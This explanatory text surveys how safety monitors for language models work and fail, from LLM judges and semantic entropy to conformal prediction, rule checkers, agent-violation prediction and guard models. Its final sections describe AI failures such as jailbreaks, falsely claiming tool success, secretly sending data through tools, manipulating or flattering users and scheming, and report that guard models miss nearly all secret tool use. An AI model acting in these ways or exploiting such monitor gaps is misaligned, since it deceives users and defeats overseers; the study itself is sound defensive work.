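In this example, a language model acts as the judge and labels the same first 1,000 responses. It recognises 45 of the 50 unsafe responses and wrongly labels 38 of the 950 safe ones as unsafe, so 95.7% of its labels are right. If the monitor's mistakes are independent of the judge's, the monitor flags about 40 of the 83 responses the judge labels unsafe, and its recall appears to be 48% instead of its true 80%. If the monitor flags the same 38 safe responses as the judge, its recall could appear to be 94%. The two could plausibly share mistakes if both are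 language models with similar training.

Researchers often report the agreement between a judge and people as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the judge in the example, pₒ is 0.957 and pₑ is about 0.875, so kappa is about 0.66.

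Several papers from 2026 report values in this region, though they vary widely. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports the highest, 0.86, based on one person's labels for 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. *Chain of Risk* found 0.74 for final responses and 0.71 for the models' written reasoning, in a sample of 80. In *EUDAIMONIA*, six people checked whether 90 responses broke a given rule. Their kappa with the judge was 0.71, only slightly lower than their kappa with each other, 0.76. *IndicSafe* reports 0.64 for 3,000 responses, mostly in South Asian languages.

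Agreement was much weaker in *MHSafeEval* (2026), which concerns mental-health counselling. The judge and the experts agreed on 78% to 87% of responses, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is so common that two labellers would often agree by chance.

Judges also seem less dependable on professional advice than on obvious harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers in several languages and wordings. They measured how consistent the judges were, not whether they agreed with people. The judges were more consistent on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of the advice unsafe because a language model should not give it, while the others did not. Aircraft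 maintenance is also a regulated field, so an airline could get very different results for the same monitor depending on which judge it chose.

Even a change in a response's style can affect its label. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that such changes could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

The results were worst for responses to deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests, many of them disguised to get around a model's safeguards. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, four safety judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out most plain refusals. But on some kinds of request the judges were almost unanimously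 wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped.

A company can correct for a judge's errors if it knows how common they are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating them from a set of responses that people have also labelled. The corrected share of unsafe responses is

(measured share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1),

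where specificity is the share of safe responses that the judge labels safe. In the example, this gives (0.083 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.05, which is the true share.

The correction is unreliable when harm is rare. If one response in 10,000 is unsafe, the same judge labels about 4% of responses unsafe, about 400 times the true share. If the judge's specificity is 95.9% but the company assumes 96%, the corrected share is still about 13 times too high. The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled set and on the responses being measured, which the results on style and attacks give reason to doubt. The company therefore needs human labels for the kind of responses it will monitor, except for torque values and task numbers, which a program can check against the manual.

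## What changes when the output is text

A monitor for a perception network can rely on four properties of the output: the network chooses from a short list of labels, only one label is right, the probability belongs to the chosen label, and the whole answer arrives at once. A language model's output has none of these properties, and each difference undermines a different kind of monitor.

### From labels to sentences

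The box method checks a new image against the boxes for the class the network predicted, so it needs a fixed list of classes. Text has no such list, but a builder could treat every token as a class. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a layer of 4,000 neurons, this would mean storing a manageable 800 million numbers. However, the boxes for the token "25" would only describe the passages in which the model writes "25", and would not show whether 25 is the right torque. The monitor would also check every token, so if it raised a false alarm on one token in 1,000, independently, it would flag about 39% of harmless 500-token responses at least once.

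Ensembles and repeated runs fail for another reason. They treat disagreement as a warning sign, which works when the answers are labels that either match or don't. With text, a monitor that compares words would raise an alarm about "Tighten it to 25 N·m" and "The torque is 25 newton-metres", even though they give the same instruction. It might also accept "Reuse the seal" and "Never reuse the seal" as agreeing, because they differ by only one word.

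A threshold on the highest probability is unreliable for text because the probability is for the next token, not the claim. A model that always gives the right torque may begin its answer with "Tighten", "The" or "Use" about equally often, so the highest probability is only about a third. Once the model has written "25 inch-", the token "pounds" gets a probability close to 1, whether or not the unit is right. Multiplying the token probabilities makes long answers look doubtful. At 0.95 per token, a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.36 and a 100-token answer has 0.006. Researchers often average the logarithms instead, which corrects for length but still mixes variation in wording with variation in facts.

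A response also appears gradually. "The dent is acceptable" may be the start of "The dent is acceptable only if it is less than 1 mm deep", so a monitor that judges the response halfway through can misjudge it. If the monitor waits for the end, the technician may already have acted on the beginning, so it matters how early a monitor can recognise unsafe text.

Errors also carry over from one sentence to the next, because the model's own mistakes become part of the text it continues from. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, split long responses into claims and checked each one. In models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported when the previous claim was, and the ratio grew with model size. Among six models of one family, the share of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of a response to roughly 72% at the end in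 the smallest model, and from 11% to about 28% in the largest. The paper's title refers to the greater relative increase in the largest model, which was still far more accurate at the end of a response than the smallest was at the start.

Finally, as the example of the maintenance adviser showed, whether text is harmful depends on the conversation and on facts outside it. A monitor that receives only the response cannot determine whether a reply such as "Yes, that's fine" is harmful.

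### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the problem of wording by measuring how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. Their method rests on entropy, a standard measure of spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers of type i. H is 0 if all the answers are the same, and ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), if ten answers all differ.

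The first step is to ask the model the same question several times, with random draws at a temperature of 1. Suppose the maintenance adviser answers a question about a bolt ten times:

| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| 25 newton-metres | 3 |
| Tighten it to 25 N·m | 3 |
| The torque is 25 N·m | 2 |
| 25 inch-pounds | 2 |

If the monitor treats each wording as a separate type, the shares are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.37 nats. Differences in phrasing account for most of this apparently serious disagreement.

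The second step groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if another language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. This takes 9 comparisons in each direction if all ten answers mean the same thing, and 45 if they all differ.

In the last step, the program calculates the entropy of the groups. The first three wordings form one group with a share of 0.8, and "25 inch-pounds" forms another with 0.2. The semantic entropy is

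−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats.

The only remaining difference between the answers is the unit, and a wrong unit could damage the aircraft. The main version of the method weights each answer by its probability, so it needs grey-box access. A discrete version counts the answers instead, as in this example, and performed about as well. A customer who receives only text from the supplier can therefore use the discrete version.

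Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and simple arithmetic. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and entropy without grouping averaged 0.691. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.687 and did worse on kinds of questions it had not seen in training. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no labelled examples.

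The program can group answers wrongly. When one answer gave the year a television service started and two others gave the exact date, it put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although all three were right. Long passages are harder to group, because a model that rewrites a biography may describe the person's family where it first described their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy over the questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

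Generating ten extra answers also takes about ten times as much compute as generating the original response, before any comparisons. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, a version of the method by Kossen and colleagues that needs less compute because a small classifier estimates the entropy from the model's activations.

### Errors that stay the same

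If the adviser answers "25 inch-pounds" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is 0 and the monitor raises no alarm, even if the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues said they aimed to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one random draw to the next, and not errors that a model has learned from its training data. *Semantic Energy* (2025) attributes this weakness to the use of probabilities, which measure an answer only against the model's other possible answers, not against the facts. The softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10, so it discards their overall level. The paper's method still groups answers by meaning but uses the raw scores.

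In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy poorly separated right from wrong answers on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. It averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and its AUROC was only 0.58. Classifiers that used the model's activations reached 0.77 to 0.92 on the same task. According to *HACK* (2025), more hallucinations had low semantic entropy at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

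Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how common such errors are. They asked two fairly small models factual questions in many wordings and with several decoding settings. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they got 62% right under at least one variation and 36% wrong under all of them. Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors "confabulations", the word Farquhar and colleagues use for arbitrary ones. On average, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the others. The two rates may be similar because a model can give a different wrong answer each time, which counts as a persistent error but still raises the entropy.

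When the instructions allowed the models to answer "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of the wrongly answered questions, because the models expressed uncertainty about most of them. The detectors missed 50% of the errors that remained, though this varied widely between detectors. A company should therefore let its model decline to answer before paying for a detector, and expect the detector to do worse afterwards. Among the uncertainty signals, those from internal activations worked best on persistent errors, which again gives the company that built the model an advantage over its customers.

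Entropy is also a poor guide to whether a reference is correct. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between entropy and truth reversed for questions about citations, and recommends looking citations up. An invented task number in a maintenance answer is a similar false reference. The paper adds that a threshold set on one mixture of questions will not transfer directly to another.

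In long responses, semantic entropy misses many of the errors that follow from earlier ones. Chakrabarti found that it was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a series, and the later claims were almost four times as common as the first ones. Once a model has written that a part is made of titanium, most of its continuations will agree, so resampling them reveals little disagreement. A monitor should therefore test each claim as a separate question, without the preceding text.

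### Conformal prediction

Semantic entropy produces a score, and someone has to choose a threshold for it. Conformal prediction is a way to choose one with a guaranteed error rate. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

The method is easiest to follow with labels. The builder takes 99 images with known labels that the network did not see in training. Each image gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a high score means that the network did badly. The builder sorts the scores and uses the 90th lowest as the threshold. In general, with n examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image x, the set is

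C(x) = {all labels y for which 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q}.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives 0.70 to "pedestrian", 0.20 to "cyclist" and 0.10 to "animal", the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the set has more than one label.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct label. The argument works for any network, because a bad one produces larger sets. But the 90% is an average over all images. If one image in ten shows dusk, the sets could include the correct label for 95% of daylight images and only 45% of dusk images.

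Free text has too many possible answers to list and test each one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead remove doubtful claims from a single answer. A program splits the answer into claims and gives each a confidence score, for example the share of other sampled answers that support it. For calibration, people mark the false claims in a set of answers, and the builder records the highest score of any false claim in each answer. With 99 answers and a permitted error rate of 10%, the 90th lowest of these scores becomes the threshold. The program then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the threshold. The probability that all the remaining claims are true is at least 90%.

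An empty answer meets this guarantee because it contains no false claims. If more than a tenth of the calibration answers contain a false claim that the model repeats in every sample, the threshold rises to the maximum score and the program deletes everything. The guarantee doesn't limit the deletion of true statements, which is a problem for maintenance, where a missing step can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Deletions can also leave a conclusion without the steps that support it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning and requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

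The guarantee of conformal prediction assumes that new cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated 16 models on multiple-choice questions from one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, was supposed to be at least 90%. It was much lower for every model on some pairs, and several models missed 90% on more than half of the pairs. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones raised the median coverage of every model and made the sets somewhat larger. This method needs a batch of prompts from the new subject, though not their answers, and Lin and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work.

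The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied only the temperature and numerical precision at which eight models ran. Coverage was 90.2% when the settings were the same for calibration and use. When they calibrated with different settings but kept the settings in use fixed, coverage fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The toy vocabulary from the background section shows how this can happen. At a temperature of 1, the second token has a probability of 0.24, which is above the limit of 0.15, so it is included in the set. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability falls to 0.12 and it is excluded, even if it is the right answer.

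Operators often lower a model's numerical precision to save memory, and a customer who rents the model may never be told. Calibrating separately for every setting the operator might use and adopting the loosest threshold preserves the guarantee for those settings, but it enlarges the prediction sets. This remedy doesn't extend to prompts, because they can't all be listed in advance, and someone who searches for a prompt that defeats the monitor is deliberately choosing cases unlike the calibration set.

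### Narrowing the output

Many of these difficulties disappear if the model cannot write freely. At each step, the program that runs the model can assign zero probability to every token that would break a required format and rescale the other probabilities. The model then has to produce one of the permitted forms.

The narrowest form of text output is a fixed list of commands. A car that takes spoken requests could let its language model choose only among "slow down", "change lane", "pull over" and "ask again". This turns the model into a classifier with four labels, so a builder can draw boxes for each command or calculate a conformal set. If the set contains both "slow down" and "pull over", the car can ask the passenger which one they meant.

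Structured fields allow more variety. The maintenance adviser could fill in a form with a task number, a part number, a torque value, a unit and the steps in order. An ordinary program can look up the task number in the index, compare the torque value and unit with the manual, and check that no steps are missing or out of order. For the dent, the form could require the measured depth and the permitted limit, and the program could work out the verdict itself. These checks cover most of the hazards in the earlier table without estimating the model's confidence. Engineers can also trace the checking program to its requirements in the traditional way.

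A tool call is a structured request from the model to another program, such as an order for a spare part. The checker can examine the request before the program carries it out, so there is no risk that a person will act on a half-read answer.

A valid form can still have the wrong content. If the model confuses two bolts, it may enter a part number and a torque that match each other but belong to the wrong bolt. Technicians will also want to ask some questions that do not fit the form. If the airline adds a remarks field for them, the model can write "the locking wire is optional" there, which brings back all the problems of free text.

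### Checking responses against written rules

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, distinguishes three kinds of monitoring. Syntactic monitoring, which includes format checks, filters out forbidden words or patterns. Semantic monitoring enforces the rules of a field, and predictive monitoring anticipates violations. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, built a semantic monitor that works on ordinary prose.

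An expert first writes rules in a simple logical language. One of the examples comes from Singapore's railway regulations:

InRailway(x) ⇒ not ChewGum(x)

The expert also describes each condition in words, such as "a person x is in some part of railway premises". A language model reads the text to be checked and decides whether each condition is true, false or unknown for each person. The system then uses only logic. If a passage describes Alex chewing gum on a train, both conditions are true for Alex and the rule is broken. The system can also derive new facts from the rules and ask the monitored model about them. If the model accepts that 15.2 is greater than 15.12 but denies that ten times 15.2 is greater than ten times 15.12, one of its answers must be wrong.

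In the main test, models had to find violations of the railway regulations in 304 short scenarios, of which 280 contained one. A researcher encoded 31 of the 53 regulations in three days. Zhang and colleagues counted an alarm if either the model or the rule checker found a violation:

| Model | Violations found alone | With RvLLM | Safe scenarios accepted alone | With RvLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
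| GPT 4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 82.6% |

Adding a second source of alarms raised the share of violations found by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points across 13 models. A second source can never lower this share, so false alarms matter as much. The evidence on false alarms is weak because there were only 24 safe scenarios, and one false alarm changes the rate by about 4 points.

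In a test on 40 exam questions about inequalities, such a monitor caught 12 of the weakest model's 23 wrong solutions (52.2%). It missed eight because their errors broke none of the three rules the team had written, and three because the language model that read the solutions misinterpreted them. With a weaker model as the reader, the monitor caught only five. All these models date from early 2025 or before. A current model would probably read the solutions more accurately, but the monitor would still miss errors that no rule covers.

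The logic is easy to assure, but a neural network has to extract its facts from the text. If the network misses that Alex is on a train, the logic draws a valid conclusion from a false premise. Where the monitored model can fill in structured fields directly, the monitor doesn't need this extraction step, but it then depends on the fields matching the real situation.

### Predicting violations by an agent

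An agent, a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, can get into danger gradually. Turning on a stove is safe, and so is leaving the kitchen, but leaving the stove on unattended for long enough may start a fire. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates where a sequence of actions is likely to lead.

Experts choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. The answers at any moment form a state, so three conditions allow at most 2³ = 8 states. The builder records the agent at work and counts how often one state follows another. These counts give the probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

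A small invented example shows how the prediction works. With the stove on and the agent in the kitchen, suppose that the agent next turns the stove off in 70% of cases and leaves the room in 30%. Once outside, it returns in time in 80% of cases and stays away too long in 20%. If u is the probability of an eventual violation from inside the kitchen and v the probability from outside, then

u = 0.3v and v = 0.8u + 0.2,

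which gives u ≈ 0.08 and v ≈ 0.26. The probability of remaining safe is 92% in the kitchen and 74% outside. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 stays silent while the agent is in the kitchen and intervenes as soon as it leaves, before it has broken the rule.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. On an alarm, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

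| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

By the measures from the previous section, these rates give stopping at a threshold of 0.9 a safety gain of 0.38 and an availability cost of 0.49. Warning at the same threshold has a safety gain of 0.27 and an availability cost of 0.12. The warning preserves much more useful work, but it relies on the agent to act on it, and about one run in seven still ended unsafely.

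The same method predicted traffic violations and collisions for Apollo, a driving system that contains neural networks and hand-written rules but no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned of every violation in seven scenarios. The warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest would have been too late to be useful. At 0.5, the monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of the safe cases, and at 0.7 in all of them. A threshold that works for a household agent can therefore cause too many false alarms in a car.

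The predictions also depend on the recorded runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 per scenario, but they calculate that a formal guarantee for the property the monitor checks would need 185 to 1,016. Even that guarantee would assume that the chosen conditions capture everything relevant about the past. If the agent behaves differently after an interruption and no condition records interruptions, the probabilities will be wrong no matter how many runs the builder collects.

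The monitor checks only the chosen conditions. It can track the stove and the agent's location, but it will not detect a pan of oil next to the flame unless an expert has included that condition. It also does not check what the agent tells people, so an agent could follow every rule about the stove while telling its owner to pour water on burning oil.

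## Testing perception-network monitors on language models

Several teams have tested monitors designed for perception networks on language models. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (Xie, Song and colleagues, April 2024) is an early large comparison of eight monitoring methods on eight models, from open models with about 7 billion weights, such as LLaMA and Vicuna, to GPT-4. The seven sets of tasks covered question answering, text continuation, translation and programming. The models are now old, but the study shows in detail how each method performs when the output is text.

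### How early harm shows

Xie and colleagues wanted a monitor to stop a response while the model was still writing it. This only helps if the harm shows early, so they began with a pilot study. They collected responses that automatic checks had found untruthful, toxic or faulty, and cut each one off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three people then judged the fragments from a random sample of 50 responses, and for two of the tasks a program judged them as well. These are the shares recognised from the first quarter alone:

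| Unsafe response | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Untruthful answer | 88% | 64% |
| Toxic continuation of a text | 71% | 78% |
| Faulty computer program | 8% | Not tested |

An untruthful answer often starts with the false claim. When asked how the Sun's position at birth affects personality, LLaMA began by saying that the position has a major impact, and nothing later in the answer could make that true. Faults in computer programs are much harder to see. Even when shown three quarters of the code, people recognised only 15% of the faulty programs.

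One of the paper's examples shows how easily a reader can misjudge unfinished code. The task was to check whether a list of numbers is monotonic, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling. The fragment correctly returned "true" for every list of two numbers, since two numbers can't switch direction, but Xie and colleagues call this an error.

The maintenance adviser's mistakes would probably be more like the faulty programs than the toxic texts. A missing step, for example, is detectable only after the model has passed the point where the step belonged. The pilot study also used only unsafe responses, so it could not measure a false alarm rate, and a person who called every fragment unsafe would score 100%.

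### A single box for safe text

For the main comparison, Xie and colleagues had to adapt the box method, which normally keeps a separate box for each class. They recorded a model's activations near the output while it produced safe responses, then built one box from those activations. During operation, the monitor counts the tokens whose activations fall outside the box and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each model and task.

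Counting tokens avoids raising an alarm for every unusual token, which matters because language models have wide layers. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example, but with 4,000 neurons instead of 84, 98% of normal tokens would fall outside the box.

The second white-box method groups the recorded activations into clusters and measures how far a new token is from the nearest cluster centre. Four grey-box methods score each token by either the entropy of the next-token probabilities or how improbable the chosen token was, then take the average or the maximum over the tokens written so far. The black-box method, SelfCheckGPT, normally compares a response with other samples from the same model. Xie and colleagues changed it for some tasks so that a second model answers a question such as whether the text is toxic. As a baseline, they included a monitor that raises alarms at random.

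The results for Vicuna on *TruthfulQA* show why the safety gain has to be read together with the cost. About 34 of every 100 answers were untruthful. The last two columns are estimates derived from the published scores:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | AUROC | Untruthful answers flagged, of 34 | Truthful answers flagged, of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 14 | 35 |
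| SelfCheckGPT | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 9 | 24 |
| Box method | 0.26 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 26 | 54 |
| Distance to cluster centre | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 19 | 31 |
| Average entropy | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 9 | 18 |

The box method's availability cost of 1.03 would be impossible if it were simply the share of useful responses blocked. Xie and colleagues use a different scale, which their appendix explains. A false alarm costs 2 points and a correct alarm earns back 0.2. With 26 correct alarms and 54 false ones in 100 answers, the cost is

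(54 × 2 − 26 × 0.2) / 100 = 1.03.

The box method therefore flagged about 76% of the untruthful answers and 82% of the truthful ones. Average entropy flagged about 26% and 27%, respectively. At these thresholds, neither monitor distinguished untruthful answers from truthful ones.

These estimates are rough. The random monitor should flag the same share of truthful and untruthful answers, but by the same calculation it flagged 41% of the untruthful answers and 54% of the truthful ones, so the published costs may be too high for every method. The AUROC values also look better than the counts, which suggests that the scores partly separated truthful from untruthful answers but the thresholds were poorly chosen.

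Xie and colleagues recommend the box method for question answering and translation when safety is vital, because it usually had the highest safety gain on those tasks. But it often achieved this by raising alarms almost all the time. On *Natural Questions* with LLaMA 2, it left no residual hazard but had a cost of 1.53, meaning it flagged about 97% of the truthful answers.

The grey-box methods had one clear success. CodeLLaMA failed 54% of the 164 programming problems in *HumanEval*, and maximum entropy caught about 78% of the failures while flagging roughly 27% of the working programs. But on a second set of programming problems, it flagged more than 90% of the working programs. The grey-box methods are also fast. On Vicuna, average entropy took about 16 millionths of a second, the box method a quarter of a second and SelfCheckGPT 1.4 seconds.

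OpenAI did not give outsiders access to its models' activations, so Xie and colleagues could not use the white-box methods on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They tested the remaining methods on 100 cases from each set. Entropy gave the highest safety gain on most tasks and likelihood gave the lowest cost, but the ranking changed with the model and the task.

No combination of methods did best in every test either. Xie and colleagues tried majority votes, picking one method's verdict at random, and building five versions of a white-box monitor from different samples of the data. On Vicuna, picking at random had a safety gain of 0.26 at a cost of only 0.56, better than any method alone. This result is hard to believe, because picking at random among five methods should on average give the mean of their safety gains, which is 0.14. On a programming task, picking at random did worse than several of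 the methods it picked from.

Monitors for unfinished responses often analyse a series of safety scores as the response grows. The later paper *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes CRC Monitor, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, which uses a single score and performs nearly as well.

### Guard models and failures they have not seen

Xie and colleagues did not test whether an out-of-distribution detector can help a guard model. A fair test requires failures that the guard model has never seen, and these are hard to find because developers train commercial guard models on very large collections of unsafe conversations. If researchers found and published a new kind of failure, developers would probably add it to the next version's training data.

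Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, solved this by training their own guard models on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, provides 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, with seven kinds of failure deliberately left out. The web text used to train the underlying models probably included such failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later training.

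Four of the missing kinds involve unusual prompts. In jailbreaks, a user words a harmful request to get around the model's safeguards. In one kind of deception, the model claims that a tool worked when it failed or did not exist. In another, it uses a tool secretly, for example to send private data to a third party. The fourth kind is code with security holes.

The other three combine ordinary prompts with unusual responses. The model may flatter the user to an extreme degree, try to control what the user does, or "scheme", which here means that it mentions being tested and plans later harm in its written reasoning.

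Feng and colleagues added two main detectors to the guard model. The first measures perplexity, which is high when a model trained on safe conversations finds the text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and n is the number of tokens. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 20 if every token has a probability of 0.05. The second detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, as for images, to compare the guard model's activations at the last token of a conversation with those recorded on safe training conversations.

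The monitor adds the scores together:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

A larger λ gives the detector more influence. The team chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not need the unseen failures to set it. They then set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. This table gives the recall for monitors based on Gemma 2, an open model from Google, in its version with 9 billion weights:

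| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Secret use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
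| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The detectors raised average recall from 39% to about 45%. This average includes the familiar conversations in the first row. For the seven unseen kinds alone, recall rose from 31% to 39% with both detectors. The improvement was largest for jailbreaks.

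The guard model still missed almost all of the last three kinds of failure. It flagged 1% of harmless conversations, but only 0.6% of conversations with false claims about tools and none with insecure code. In the training data, tools always worked and conversations about them were safe, so the guard model apparently learned to treat any conversation about tools as safe.

Perplexity can't help much here because it averages over the whole conversation. In one test case, a user asks for a pizza and the model calls a function that calculates mortgage payments, but only a few of the tokens are surprising. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, of which 495 have a probability of 0.5 and five have a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity is about 2.13, compared with 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5. Flattery is easier to detect because the unusual language fills the response. A wrong unit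 from the maintenance adviser would raise perplexity as little as the mortgage call does.

The Mahalanobis distance helped most with failures whose activations lay far from those of the training conversations. In the largest guard model that Feng and colleagues examined, the activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and control also fell along this line, so the Mahalanobis detector helped less with them. Conversations about tools and insecure code lay further from the line, and the detector produced its largest relative gains in recall on these, though recall had started close to zero.

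An ensemble of five guard models had an average recall of only 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard model. The five models' scores were highly correlated, so they tended to miss the same failures.

### The price of flagging the unfamiliar

Adding detectors to a small guard model can match the recall of a larger one with less compute. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, a guard model with 1.5 billion weights had an average recall of 29.3%, which rose to 36.7% with both detectors. A guard model with 32 billion weights, about 20 times as many, reached 36.0% without detectors. This did not hold for the Gemma models, where the smallest guard model reached 34.8% with both detectors and the largest reached 40.4% alone.

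The main cost is false alarms on conversations that are unfamiliar but harmless. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili by machine and ran the monitors on them:

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

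The 20 examples removed most of these false alarms, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that a new kind of conversation is harmless. But someone has to notice and check each new kind, and the false alarm rate of 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%.

Even a little unfamiliar traffic could cancel the detector's advantage. Suppose 1% of harmless conversations are as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones. The monitor with the Mahalanobis distance then flags almost all of these and 1% of the rest, so its false alarm rate is about 2%. A company that accepts this many false alarms could instead lower the guard model's threshold. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the guard model alone had an average recall of 44.1%, almost the same as the 44.8% with the detector. The detector would be more useful for an airline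 whose technicians all ask similar questions in English than for a public chatbot.

Developers could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure and hope that it generalises. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained one guard model on six of the seven missing kinds and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six separate guard models, each trained on one of those six kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six models flagged it. The single model saw the same examples as the six models combined, so the comparison shows whether variety itself helps.

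With the smallest Gemma model, the single guard model caught 70% of the scheming, while the six separate guard models together caught 36%. The single model caught 43% of the flattery, and the six together caught 50%. More varied training data can therefore help a lot with one failure and not at all with another, and a developer cannot predict from the training data alone which failures it will help with.

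### Distance from a list of unsafe sentences

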